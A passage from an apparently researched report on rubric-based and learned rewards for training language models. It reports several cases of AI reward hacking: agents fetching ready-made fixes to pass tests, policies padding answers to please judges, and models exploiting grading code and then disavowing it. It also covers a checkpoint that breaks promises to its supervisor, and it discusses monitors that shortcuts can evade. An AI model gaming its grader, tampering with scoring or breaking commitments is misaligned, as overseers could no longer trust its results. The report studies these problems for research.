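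2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model treats it as too coarse and writes two narrower ones.
3. Filters remove criteria that overlap with or contradict others, and those that favour answers from a weak model over answers from a strong one.
4. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. By then, an average of 7.4 criteria has grown to about 20.

They justify having more criteria with a bound on how often a rubric picks the worse of two answers. If all m criteria are equally informative and equally correlated, it is

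chance of a wrong verdict ≤ exp(−(μ²/2σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

Here μ is how strongly a criterion tends to favour the better answer, σ is the size of its random error, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of different criteria. The last factor is the same formula that gave about two effective votes for nine judges. With a correlation of 0.3, 7 criteria are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and 20 are equivalent to only 3.0. Splitting criteria therefore helps little unless the new ones measure different things. Shen and colleagues also adjust the weights so that a group of largely redundant criteria doesn't dominate the score.

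They tested the rubrics on two sets of paired answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. The first, JudgeBench, covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The second, PPE, uses about 10,200 human choices between chatbot answers as its gold standard.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | Human choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written from the question and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
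| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| Split and filtered, with adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics written from the question alone made the judge much worse. On the human choices, every kind of rubric except the refined one did worse than no rubric, so explicit criteria are not necessarily better than a general impression. Refinement fixed the problem on this test, though the judge still disagreed with people on about a quarter of the pairs.

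In training, the gains were smaller. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general assistant tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9 before training, 79.2 after training with ordinary rubrics and 82.8 after training with refined ones. On HealthBench-Hard, the three scores were 55.9, 59.3 and 61.7. Shen and colleagues also report that training reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier methods, but each policy's reward came from its own rubrics, so the percentages are weak evidence of relative quality. Both benchmarks also grade answers against criteria, so they can't show whether readers without a rubric would prefer the result, the comparison that exposed the problem in the Scale AI study.

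One of their own examples suggests that the problem could persist. A user asks for an email selling a website-speed service and wants it as short as possible. The first draft of the rubric has 7 criteria, including a limit of 100 words and an instruction to leave out technical details. The refined version has 30. The word limit has gone, and one criterion asks for language that is "succinct yet informative". The others ask for an analogy, a case study, statistics, a sense of urgency and the specific technologies involved. An email that satisfied them all would not be short. (The adjusted weights may give brevity more than a thirtieth of the score, but probably not enough to outweigh the rest.)

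The splitting rule may be partly responsible. If most of the sample answers are under 100 words, a 100-word limit doesn't distinguish between them, so the method treats it as too coarse. That makes sense for ranking those eight answers, but in training, a standard that every sample meets can still be worth keeping because it stops the policy from violating it later.

Similarly, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter favoring a stronger model's answers can fail when people prefer caution, brevity or an honest expression of uncertainty. They recommend turning it off or adjusting it in such cases.

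### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout*, by Minglai Yang and colleagues at Scale AI, makes a rubric's criteria harder to exploit without changing them. At each training step, the method drops a new random 30% to 50% of the criteria and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same criteria because GRPO compares them with each other. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

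Leaving out criteria at random doesn't change, on average, which answers training favours, but it adds noise, especially to answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 6 points, one by meeting a single criterion worth 6 and the other by meeting six criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 3 points. The first lead is either 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second has a standard deviation of only 1.2. A trick that satisfies one criterion should therefore be harder to learn than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

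They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the gold score by marking answers to new questions, from HealthBench-Hard in medicine and a benchmark called ResearchQA in science. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half hidden | Science, full rubric | Science, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
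| Best gold score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria mostly slowed the decline after the peak. The science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. At step 600, Claude rejected more than 40% of the medical criteria that the training judge had accepted, even with half of them hidden. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from hiding criteria, especially in medicine, but one without a reliable gold score would have more room for error.

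The benefit was greatest on criteria that require real content. In science, the share of comparison criteria that the policy met rose from 41.9% to 55.9%. Without dropout, the late science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because a policy can still earn reward from one copy while another is hidden. If three criteria repeat the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and hiding each group as a unit raises that to 50%. Hiding groups instead of individual criteria added another 0.8 to 2.8 points to the gold score.

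Concentrating on fewer criteria seems to have the opposite effect. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directs more of the reward towards criteria the current policy can learn from. When Yang and colleagues tried a simplified version in medicine, the gold score late in training was 27.0, below the 28.2 for ordinary training.

Dropout can't add a missing criterion to a rubric. The gold judge also scored answers against rubrics, so the higher scores don't show that the answers became more concise or more useful to a reader. Almost every set-up had only one run, so the differences of one or two points in medicine are uncertain.

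### Standards that resist being written down

Some omissions from a rubric are easy to fix by adding a line such as "under 100 words" or "contains no false statements", but other standards are harder to put into a checklist. *RIFT*, by Qi, Dickens and colleagues, sorts the flaws of rubrics into eight types so that developers can look for them directly instead of inferring them from training results.

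Proportion is one quality that is hard to capture by adding up separate marks. Whether a detail belongs in an answer depends on what else is there and who is reading, but a sum gives the thirtieth detail as much credit as the third. A judge that sees the whole rubric and gives one overall score can take proportion into account, and Gunjal and colleagues found that such scores worked better than adding up marks. But this gives the judge back some of the discretion the rubric was meant to remove.

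A rubric can easily require correctness, but that requirement does little to make grading easier. A judge with little expertise can apply "recommends about 150 milliequivalents" because an expert has already worked out the answer. To apply "contains no false statements", the judge has to check every claim the policy makes, including those the expert didn't anticipate, so it needs much of the expert's knowledge.

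Finding criteria that capture excellence can require excellent examples. *Chasing the Tail* looks for such criteria by comparing great answers with each other. When Shen and colleagues replaced Gemini's sample answers with those of an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 60.3%. A developer training the strongest model available has no stronger model to borrow examples from, and may need to pay people for them.

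Experts who share a rubric still apply some of their own standards when they interpret its criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, similar to how well human graders agree with each other on comparable tests. The answers in the comparison came from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained against a rubric.

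An experiment could help distinguish standards that the rubrics merely omit from those that are hard to write down. Clinicians would compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's and explain each preference, and the developer would turn their reasons into criteria and train again. If the clinicians came to prefer the trained policy after a round or two, the earlier rubrics were just incomplete. If each round produced new complaints, rubrics would still be useful, but the developer would have to keep revising them indefinitely.

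## Whether the reward can be revised as fast as the model improves

A rubric that needs endless revision can still be a good training reward if the revisions come quickly enough. Most experiments that found overoptimization kept the reward fixed, so the policy had the whole run to find the reward's errors. Developers can revise a reward whenever they notice a problem, so optimists can fairly say those experiments left out the obvious remedy.

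In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), the Qwen Team says a reward should use few resources, be faithful and be hard to game. The team thinks that most existing rewards meet only two of these demands, and that no fixed reward stays useful as the policy improves. It built four rewards for different kinds of coding work, each relying more on open-ended judgment than the one before.

### Tests with a monitor

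For bug fixes, the reward is a set of software tests. The team takes a real fix from GitHub, restores the code to its earlier state and asks the policy to repair it. An AI judge first removes tasks whose instructions are unclear or whose tests check something else. (Tasks that the policy never solved were often faulty in this way, not just hard.)

A policy can still pass the tests without debugging anything, for example by finding the original fix online. The Qwen Team had deleted later changes from the code's history and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Even so, about 4% of rollouts retrieved a ready-made solution, and these passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts.

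The team therefore added a monitor that goes through each rollout's commands, network requests and edits, and penalizes known shortcuts. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads rollouts that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any recurring new shortcut to the list. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-Bench, a test of software repair:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
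|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the last row, the sum of the other two, would have concluded that the monitor made the policy worse. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while clean passes fell sharply.

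However, the same monitor penalized shortcuts during training and counted them afterwards. A shortcut that isn't on its list counts as a clean pass, so the 0.56% rate covers only known shortcuts. Training with a monitor also rewards the policy for finding shortcuts that the monitor misses, and these could account for some of the 20-point rise in clean passes.

### Judges, users and an evaluating agent

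Tests can't measure whether a web page looks good, so the Qwen Team used rubrics of about 26 items. A judge that saw only the code and screenshots ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human raters (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91), but it agreed with the human verdict in only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. GRPO compares individual answers, so agreement on individual comparisons matters more for training.

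Policies trained on judges of this kind wrote longer and longer code, which raised the scores the judges gave them. The team replaced these judges with one that plans a series of clicks, scrolls and key presses, has a browser carry them out, and scores the result. With this judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. When the team used it to choose the best of four answers for fine-tuning, an intermediate Qwen model's score rose from 78 to 84 on the team's own human-graded test of web pages.

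The third reward comes from users. Alibaba's senior engineers had 125,528 conversations with a coding assistant, and their replies often contained a verdict, such as "no, revert it". A Qwen model labelled 535,737 rounds of these conversations. Excluding the opening requests, it labelled 76.6% of the replies neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Training then raised the probability of work that users had approved and lowered the probability of work they had rejected. The pass rate on SWE-bench Verified was 59.8%, compared with 54.2% when the model was trained to imitate all the conversations equally. On an internal software benchmark, it was 28.1%, compared with 14.8%.

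The Qwen Team decided against training a reward model on this feedback because it expected the policy to exploit one. The labels are fixed before training begins, so the policy can't influence them. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had learned to get thumbs-ups through flattery, but flattery is less likely to stop an engineer from complaining that code doesn't run. User feedback on other kinds of work may be less reliable. Somebody who receives bad business advice may thank the assistant and discover the problem a year later.

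The fourth reward is for building a whole software project from a written specification. An evaluating agent turns the specification into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it. Some fixed the project's bugs before grading it or excused failed tests. The team rewrote the agent's instructions several times and checked its choices against a hidden test suite. The share of tasks on which it picked the best project rose from 57.9% with the first numbered version to 67.4% with the fourth, then fell to 59.6% with the fifth, which added more rules. Without the hidden tests, the team might have adopted the fifth version as an improvement.

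The team used this agent only to filter examples for fine-tuning and did not train a policy against it with reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned on 9,139 filtered examples scored 23.52, compared with 21.61 for a random set of the same size and 24.75 for all 19,050 unfiltered examples. A single model had both written the example projects and evaluated them. The team argues that the evaluator must be updated along with the policy, but leaves this to future work for these long tasks.

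### Replacing criteria that no longer separate answers

Under GRPO, a criterion that every answer meets has no effect on training. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace such criteria during training and keep the rest. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write video scripts, sampling eight scripts for each request. If all eight earn full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 compares them and writes a new criterion about a remaining difference. It can replace up to three criteria at a time. The judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, then scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria before the policy update.

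In one case, all eight scripts contained every element the user had asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the events made causal sense. A script whose ending explained the earlier clues kept full marks, while one that revealed its ghost to be a fear of failure got zero, because that explanation left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues also varied what the new criteria looked for:

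| Training reward | Script quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 71.98 |
| New criteria reward good qualities | 73.96 |
| New criteria penalize flaws | 75.80 |

GPT-5.4 both wrote the revisions and gave these scores, so the scores may be biased towards the kind of script it tends to favour. A small human test supports the result, though. Five computer science PhD students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which policy each script came from. The majority preferred the policy with flaw-based revisions in 38 pairs and the one with fixed rubrics in 13. The other nine were ties or unresolved.

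The new criteria can also stop separating the scripts. Tian and colleagues followed 846 of them into the second pass through the data, and 24.5% had stopped by then. Training ended after that pass, so no request's rubric could be revised more than twice.

### Revising how the score is built

Changing the criteria doesn't always solve the problem. If a judge averages many qualities, a new criterion against invented statistics may cost a dishonest answer very little, whereas a separate penalty can cost it a lot. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, let a designer, GPT-5.4, change the criteria, the method of scoring and the formula that combines the scores. It considers a revision every 5 steps of a 120-step run. One cycle, at step 25 of a writing run, went as follows:

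1. The reward at that point was a single judge with six criteria, including specificity, originality and control of prose.
2. The designer examined recent answers and their scores. It found that answers to the same prompt were scoring too much alike, and that some of the writing read like a template.
3. It drew up several alternative repairs. The one it eventually chose tightened three criteria, so that the judge would mark down unfilled placeholders, specific-sounding details without support, and visible word counts.
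4. The old and new rewards scored the same 48 recent answers to 12 prompts. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.067 to 0.073, and none of the automatic checks found serious new problems.
5. The new reward replaced the old one. If no repair had improved on the old reward, training would have continued with it.

The wider spread gives the policy more to learn from, but doesn't by itself show that the higher-scoring answers are better. For that, Li and colleagues used two benchmarks, one for writing and one for role-play. The scores are averages over three judges, GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2:

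| Training reward | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Only the criteria revised | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Everything revised | 57.0 | 65.7 |
| The final revised reward, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

On writing tasks, full revision beat the fixed rubrics by less than half a point. It made a large difference in role-play, where fixed rubrics left the policy slightly worse than it was before training.

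The most interesting result is in the last row, where a policy trained from the start on the final version of the reward did no better than one trained on ordinary rubrics. If this holds more widely, developers can't avoid revising the reward by writing a better rubric at the outset, because different stages of training need different rewards.

Revision doesn't automatically help, however. Both Li and colleagues and Tian and colleagues tested a rival method called RLER, which keeps the original criteria and adds new ones based on the policy's current answers. In both papers it did slightly worse than fixed rubrics for each prompt. (Each team adapted RLER as a comparison for its own method, so its inventors might have got more out of it.)

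### Training a critic to find the likeliest fault

A critic can also adapt continuously, without anyone rewriting its instructions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, begin from a strict standard under which an answer is good only if it meets every criterion. If R(c) is 1 when the answer meets criterion c and 0 when it doesn't, then

quality = the minimum of R(c) over all criteria c

Finding the minimum by checking every criterion takes a lot of work for a biography and is impossible for a program, which may have endless special cases. A second model, the critic, therefore names the criterion that the answer is most likely to fail, and an outside check tests it. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models learn from the result, so the critic has to keep looking for mistakes that the current policy still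 makes.

After this training, 88.9% of the factual claims in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model were correct. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. FactScore, which compares claims with Wikipedia, provided both the checks during training and the final test.

Wu and colleagues also tried freezing the critic. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. This is direct evidence that a fixed critic becomes less effective over time and that continued training can prevent this, at least for a few rounds.

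When a smaller model wrote biographies, training with the frozen critic gave a slightly higher percentage of correct claims than training with the trained critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but fewer correct facts per biography (an average of 17.8 against 21.6). The policy had learned to make fewer claims with the frozen critic, which the percentage of correct claims doesn't measure.

The method depends on the outside check. When Wu and colleagues replaced the check's results with random ones, training left the policy slightly worse than before. A critic could suggest that a business plan overestimates demand, but there is no equivalent of Wikipedia or a test run to check that claim against.

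### What each revision costs

In Li and colleagues' writing runs, a step took 511 seconds on average with one fixed rubric for all prompts and 802 seconds with revision, so 120 steps took about 27 hours instead of 17. Each revision took the designer about 243 seconds, which adds only about 49 seconds per step when spread over five steps. Most of the remaining increase probably came from running a more elaborate reward. If developers keep adding parts to a reward and never remove any, steps will keep getting slower.

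Models wrote the revisions in *RARE* and *EvoRS*, so neither paper reports the cost of revisions that depend on experts. As a rough estimate, suppose an expert reads 50 answers before each revision and spends ten minutes on each answer. Each revision would take a little over eight hours of reading, and the 24 revisions that a schedule like that of *EvoRS* allows would take 200 hours. A company could easily afford this. The delay is a bigger problem. Five training steps took only 67 minutes, so a run that paused for one expert after every five steps would last more than eight times as long. Ten experts working in parallel would cut each pause to 50 minutes.

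Revising the reward may also take more expert work over time. If each revision needs new comparisons from experts, the data ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived implies that each further gain of the same size takes many more comparisons than the last.

Noticing an exploit also takes time. A small sample of answers will usually contain any common exploit, but recognizing it can take much longer than collecting the sample. The agent that audited the CHERRL runs could compare early answers with late ones, which a reviewer in the middle of a run can't do. User feedback is also delayed, because the company must first release a model and collect complaints. The Qwen Team still works this way, using logs of past conversations for the next round of training.

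### Whether the reviser shares the judge's blind spots

A reviser can only fix errors it can detect, and in most of this work the reviser is another language model. *RARE* and *EvoRS* both use GPT-5.4 to revise rewards that a Qwen model applies, so GPT-5.4 may catch mistakes specific to Qwen. But Hossain and colleagues found that strong judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, and a reviser won't correct an error it shares with the judge.

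The rule in *RARE* also can't distinguish a policy that has mastered a criterion from one that has learned to fool the judge, because all eight scripts can earn full marks in both cases. In the second case, the revision could remove a requirement that the scripts still fail to meet. GPT-5.4 reads the scripts too and might detect this, but its task is to write a replacement, not to check whether the marks were deserved.

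Li and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can find exploits without being told what to look for. They listed shortcuts that judges tend to overrate, such as invented authority and claims to have met the word count, and hid the list from the designer. On writing tasks, an AI auditor found these shortcuts in 7.7% of answers before training, 14.7% after training on fixed rubrics for each prompt, and 6.5% after training with revision. Human labels on 60 outputs mostly agreed with two of the AI auditors. However, the list came from answers the untrained model wrote, so the audit could have missed new tricks that a policy developed during training.

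*RLAC* largely avoids the problem on factual claims by checking them against Wikipedia, which doesn't share the critic's errors. The Qwen Team also used information from outside its models when it learned from hidden test suites that its fifth set of instructions was worse than its fourth.

### What keeping pace would look like

To show that revision keeps pace with the model, a developer would need to measure gold quality after every revision, using graders whose judgments are never used in the reward. Quality would have to keep rising over many revisions while the cost of each further point stayed roughly constant. A second run with a fixed reward and the same total budget would show whether the revisions were worth their cost. If each revision widened the spread of scores again but gold quality rose by less each time, the reward would be a rising-price bottleneck.

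None of these four papers reports such a series for open-ended work. *EvoRS* schedules enough revisions, but it uses models to judge final quality, and its main results compare finished policies. *RARE* includes human readers but allows at most two revisions per request. The Qwen Team revised its monitor throughout training and measured the result with the same monitor.

*RLAC* comes closest in form. In the biography experiment with the larger model, the critic trained alongside the policy for about 16 rounds, with roughly 4,800 checks in each. The share of correct claims dipped slightly early on, then rose from 65% to 89%. So a critic can keep pace without more checks per round when a reliable check settles each dispute, although here the same check also measured the outcome. To repeat this on research reports, a developer would need expert readers in place of Wikipedia. If they spent ten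 minutes on each report and graded 50 short reports after each round, measuring the outcome would take about 130 hours in total. Supplying all 4,800 checks at that speed would take 800 hours per round.

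## What changes when tasks are long and the agent can act

The biographies in *RLAC* were eight sentences long, and disputed claims could be checked against Wikipedia. An agent that spends a day on a research project leaves a report, some code and thousands of logged actions, and checking all of it might take another day. A judge can miss more as the work gets longer. An agent with tools to edit files and run programs may also be able to alter the evidence behind its score, or the scoring program itself.

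Most of the evidence on agents that interfere with their grading comes from tasks with mechanical rewards, such as software tests, so it applies to learned rewards only indirectly.

### How many flaws get past the judge

Suppose a judge notices each flaw in a report with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the report has n flaws, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a judge notices each flaw independently with 90% probability, the chance that it misses at least one is 41% with five flaws and 88% with twenty. To bring the chance down to 10% with twenty flaws, the judge would have to notice 99.5% of flaws.

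Whether this harms training depends on how the judge's findings become a score. If one noticed flaw is enough to fail a report, a report with five flaws passes once in 100,000 attempts, so bad work is easy to reject when it is long. But on a hard task almost every attempt has some flaw, so this rule would fail them all, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of identical scores. Partial credit does provide a signal, and the judge misses 10% of the flaws on average whatever the length. The share missed also varies less as flaws accumulate, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for five flaws and 7 for twenty.

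The 88% matters more when somebody relies on the finished work. If a report has twenty flaws and the agent fixes every one the judge points out, at least one probably remains, and a single wrong dataset can invalidate a whole analysis.

In practice, a judge's misses are unlikely to be independent. A judge that can't run the code may miss every flaw in it. If all the misses coincide, the chance that any flaw gets through stays at 10% however long the report is, but when one gets through, all twenty do. Correlated misses are worse for training, because the policy can learn which part of the work the judge can't check.

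Some flaws leave no trace in the report. One, listed in *Autonomous Research Agents*, is selecting a result after the fact from many attempts. If an agent runs 20 independent analyses on data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks like a discovery. If the agent writes up only that analysis, a judge that reads only the write-up can't detect the other 19.

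Of the 24 research systems the survey examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run. The missing records mainly hinder outsiders, since a developer can give the judge the full log of a training rollout. The developer still has to pay for the judge to read the log or run its own tests, as Qwen's evaluating agent did.

### One score for thousands of decisions

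Karpathy's complaint that a long attempt gets only one score can be put in numbers. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and a particular choice, which the policy makes in half of its attempts, raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points. With n attempts, the standard error of the measured difference is about 1/√n. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the developer needs

n = 4 / 0.05² = 1,600 attempts

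If a longer task has five times as many decisions and each matters a fifth as much, the number rises to 40,000. These figures show how quickly the signal weakens, which is as much a problem for a mechanical score as for a learned one. They don't predict what a training run will require, because training can reinforce a choice before the evidence for it is conclusive. Training can still succeed with a weak signal, as it did on AppWorld with only a final test.

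If developers score unfinished work instead, the ideal score is its chance of success:

V(h) = probability that the policy goes on to succeed, given everything it has done so far, h

V depends on the policy as well as the work. A half-finished repair might lead to success 20% of the time at the start of training and 70% later, once the policy is better at finishing repairs. A judge that learned to predict 20% will then be wrong, even if it assesses the repair itself perfectly. A reward for unfinished work can therefore become outdated even if the policy never exploits it.

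A developer could measure V by letting the current policy finish each attempt several times. This is accurate, but eight continuations from each of nine evenly spaced points would take about as much compute as 36 complete attempts. Two options that take less compute are to train a critic on old attempts or to have a judge estimate V.

### Rewards for unfinished work

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the first experiment, agents made up to eight attempts at each task, and the researchers used different scoring methods to choose which attempts to submit or continue. The benchmark's tests provided the ground truth.

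| How the attempt was chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra solved | Qwen 3.6 27B solved |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| Critic trained on other agents' attempts | 57.8–60.4% | 63.4–64.6% |
| Judge with adaptive rubrics, complete attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Judge with rubrics informed by past tasks, unfinished attempts | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

The trained critic did about as well as chance. The ranges cover four versions, which scored attempts after 20, 40, 60 or 80 turns. The critic had learned from other agents' work, with unit tests supplying the final outcomes. Yao and colleagues warn that such critics are sensitive to changes in the policy and in the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. These scores alone can't show whether such changes caused the poor result or the critic is weak everywhere. A policy keeps changing during training,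 so a critic that only works on familiar agents would need constant retraining.

The judge did better because it received new criteria for each task and stage. It could also draw on lessons from related tasks where earlier judgments had disagreed with the tests.

The second experiment used a learned reward for training. For each task, a strong model compared old attempts that had passed the tests with others that had failed, then wrote a rubric. During training, the policy, Qwen 3.5 9B, stopped after a fixed number of turns, and a judge scored the unfinished attempt without running any tests. The resulting policy solved 51.6% of new tasks on average. A policy trained on full attempts scored by the tests solved 49.7% and used about twice as many training tokens.

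This is good evidence for the optimists, since a learned reward matched a mechanical one on a fairly long task at half the cost, though Yao and colleagues call the margin small. The judge's ranking of two attempts agreed with the tests only about 60–65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A rough signal can evidently compete with an exact one if it is cheap enough and its errors don't consistently push the policy in one wrong direction.

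But the learned reward relied heavily on the mechanical one. Test results shaped the rubrics, and adjusting the criteria's weights to agree with the tests raised the judge's accuracy on new pairs from 66.4% to 72.9%. In preliminary experiments, training with rubrics that a weaker model wrote without this help couldn't match training with tests. A developer training an agent to write market research has no test results to build such rubrics from. The rubrics also stayed fixed during training, so a longer run might have taught the policy to look methodical in its early turns.

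### What works in the judge's favour

With a fixed token budget, longer rollouts mean fewer updates, which gives the policy fewer chances to discover a judge's errors. Suppose a company can generate 10 billion tokens and updates the policy after every 512 rollouts, as DeepSeek did. It gets about 1,950 updates if each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, but only about 20 if each is a million. The medical policy in *Rubric Dropout* reached its peak gold score at around step 240, so a run of 20 updates might end long before overoptimization begins.

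This protection is also a limitation, because a training run too short for the agent to learn to exploit the judge may be too short for it to learn much else. In that case computing power is the bottleneck, and the reward becomes the bottleneck only when the company buys more computing power. The agent also carries what it learns from one task to the next. If it trains on short and long tasks together, it can learn a trick with little computing power on the short ones and repeat it on the long ones.

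A second advantage is that agents leave evidence. A judge sees only the text of an essay, but can read an agent's log of the commands it ran and their output. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy, with tests as the mechanical reward. It then tried to detect the cheating with extra hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model as judge. In unambiguous cases the judge was highly effective, and the hidden tests added very little.

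Logs can also show problems that don't appear in a pass rate, as they did for the Qwen Team. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An auditor model reviewed 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at software tasks and classified 63% of those that passed the tests as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

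It is easier to tell whether an agent copied a solution than whether it gave up on a promising hypothesis too soon. The log shows both, but only the first breaks a clear rule. More evidence therefore helps a judge most with questions that are already partly mechanical to check, such as whether the agent ran an experiment and whether the number it reported matches the experiment's output.

### When the agent can reach the grading

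By mid-2025, agents were interfering with their own scoring. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, describes mechanically scored tasks in which models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task's set-up. When METR's staff asked about this behaviour, the models disavowed it and showed awareness that users wouldn't want it.

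An agent can also exploit its access in less dramatic ways. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures reward hacking with multi-step tasks in which an agent can skip a verification step, infer the answer from nearby data, or tamper with functions that affect the evaluation. The first two don't involve attacking anything, and an agent under pressure to finish might mistake them for efficient ways to do the task.

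A learned judge has no answer file for the agent to find, and a developer can run it on a separate machine where the agent can't reach it. But the agent produces much of what the judge reads. It writes the report, chooses which results to save and describes its own actions. The agent can still mislead an isolated judge this way, so developers need a log that the agent can't edit.

### Whether training makes models attend to the grader

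If a policy exploits one judge's tendency to score a phrase highly, it loses that advantage when the developer replaces the judge, but a policy that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could start adapting to the new one immediately. If training produces policies that can do this, repeatedly revising the reward will delay exploitation for less time than it seems to.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, looked for this tendency during a real training run. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can cheat by habit without thinking about a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well whenever it believes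 good behaviour will be rewarded.

Telling a model in a prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well as a test, because the model may recognize it as one. The team instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on synthetic articles, memos and other documents. One set described a grader that rewards one coding style while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure is

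gap = share using a style when the grader prefers it − share using it when the grader prefers the opposite

The documents must set the grader against another authority, because if they mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might infer that users also wanted the style the grader rewards and adopt it for their sake.

The team applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from the run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

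Højmark and colleagues then gave the models a choice that mattered more than coding style. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
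| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already had a rate close to 87% before it had read any of the documents. So by default it acted roughly as if finishing were what counted, and the documents that praised honesty had the large effect. A second scenario, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

The result has limits that matter for open-ended agentic work. The documents described an automated code grader, a mechanical reward, so the experiment doesn't show how a model treats a judge with a rubric. The rise was clearest on short Python tasks and in the promise scenario. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on ordinary agentic programming exercises, which were the closest of the four main task sets to everyday agent work. The method also partly failed validation, in which the team trained one model to please the grader, one to please the leadership and one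 to please users. The method correctly identified the target for the first two, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four task sets.

A related check on two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to reward-hack supports the measure. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. Cheating on mechanical rewards can evidently accompany a broader tendency to favour graders, though the strength of that tendency varies a lot between models.

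Other developers have seen signs of the same thing. Anthropic's monitors found signatures of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the model didn't mention grading in those cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes this as evidence of awareness, not a measurement of reward-seeking.

A model that closely follows its grader will do excellent work if the learned reward grading it is excellent. The late checkpoint, for example, became far more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But the same responsiveness would make every difference between the grader's standard and the real one more harmful. Højmark and colleagues add that wider training may not remove the tendency to follow the grader, because a reward-seeker and a model whose goal is to do the job properly behave identically wherever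 the grader is right.

### Misconduct where grading is visible

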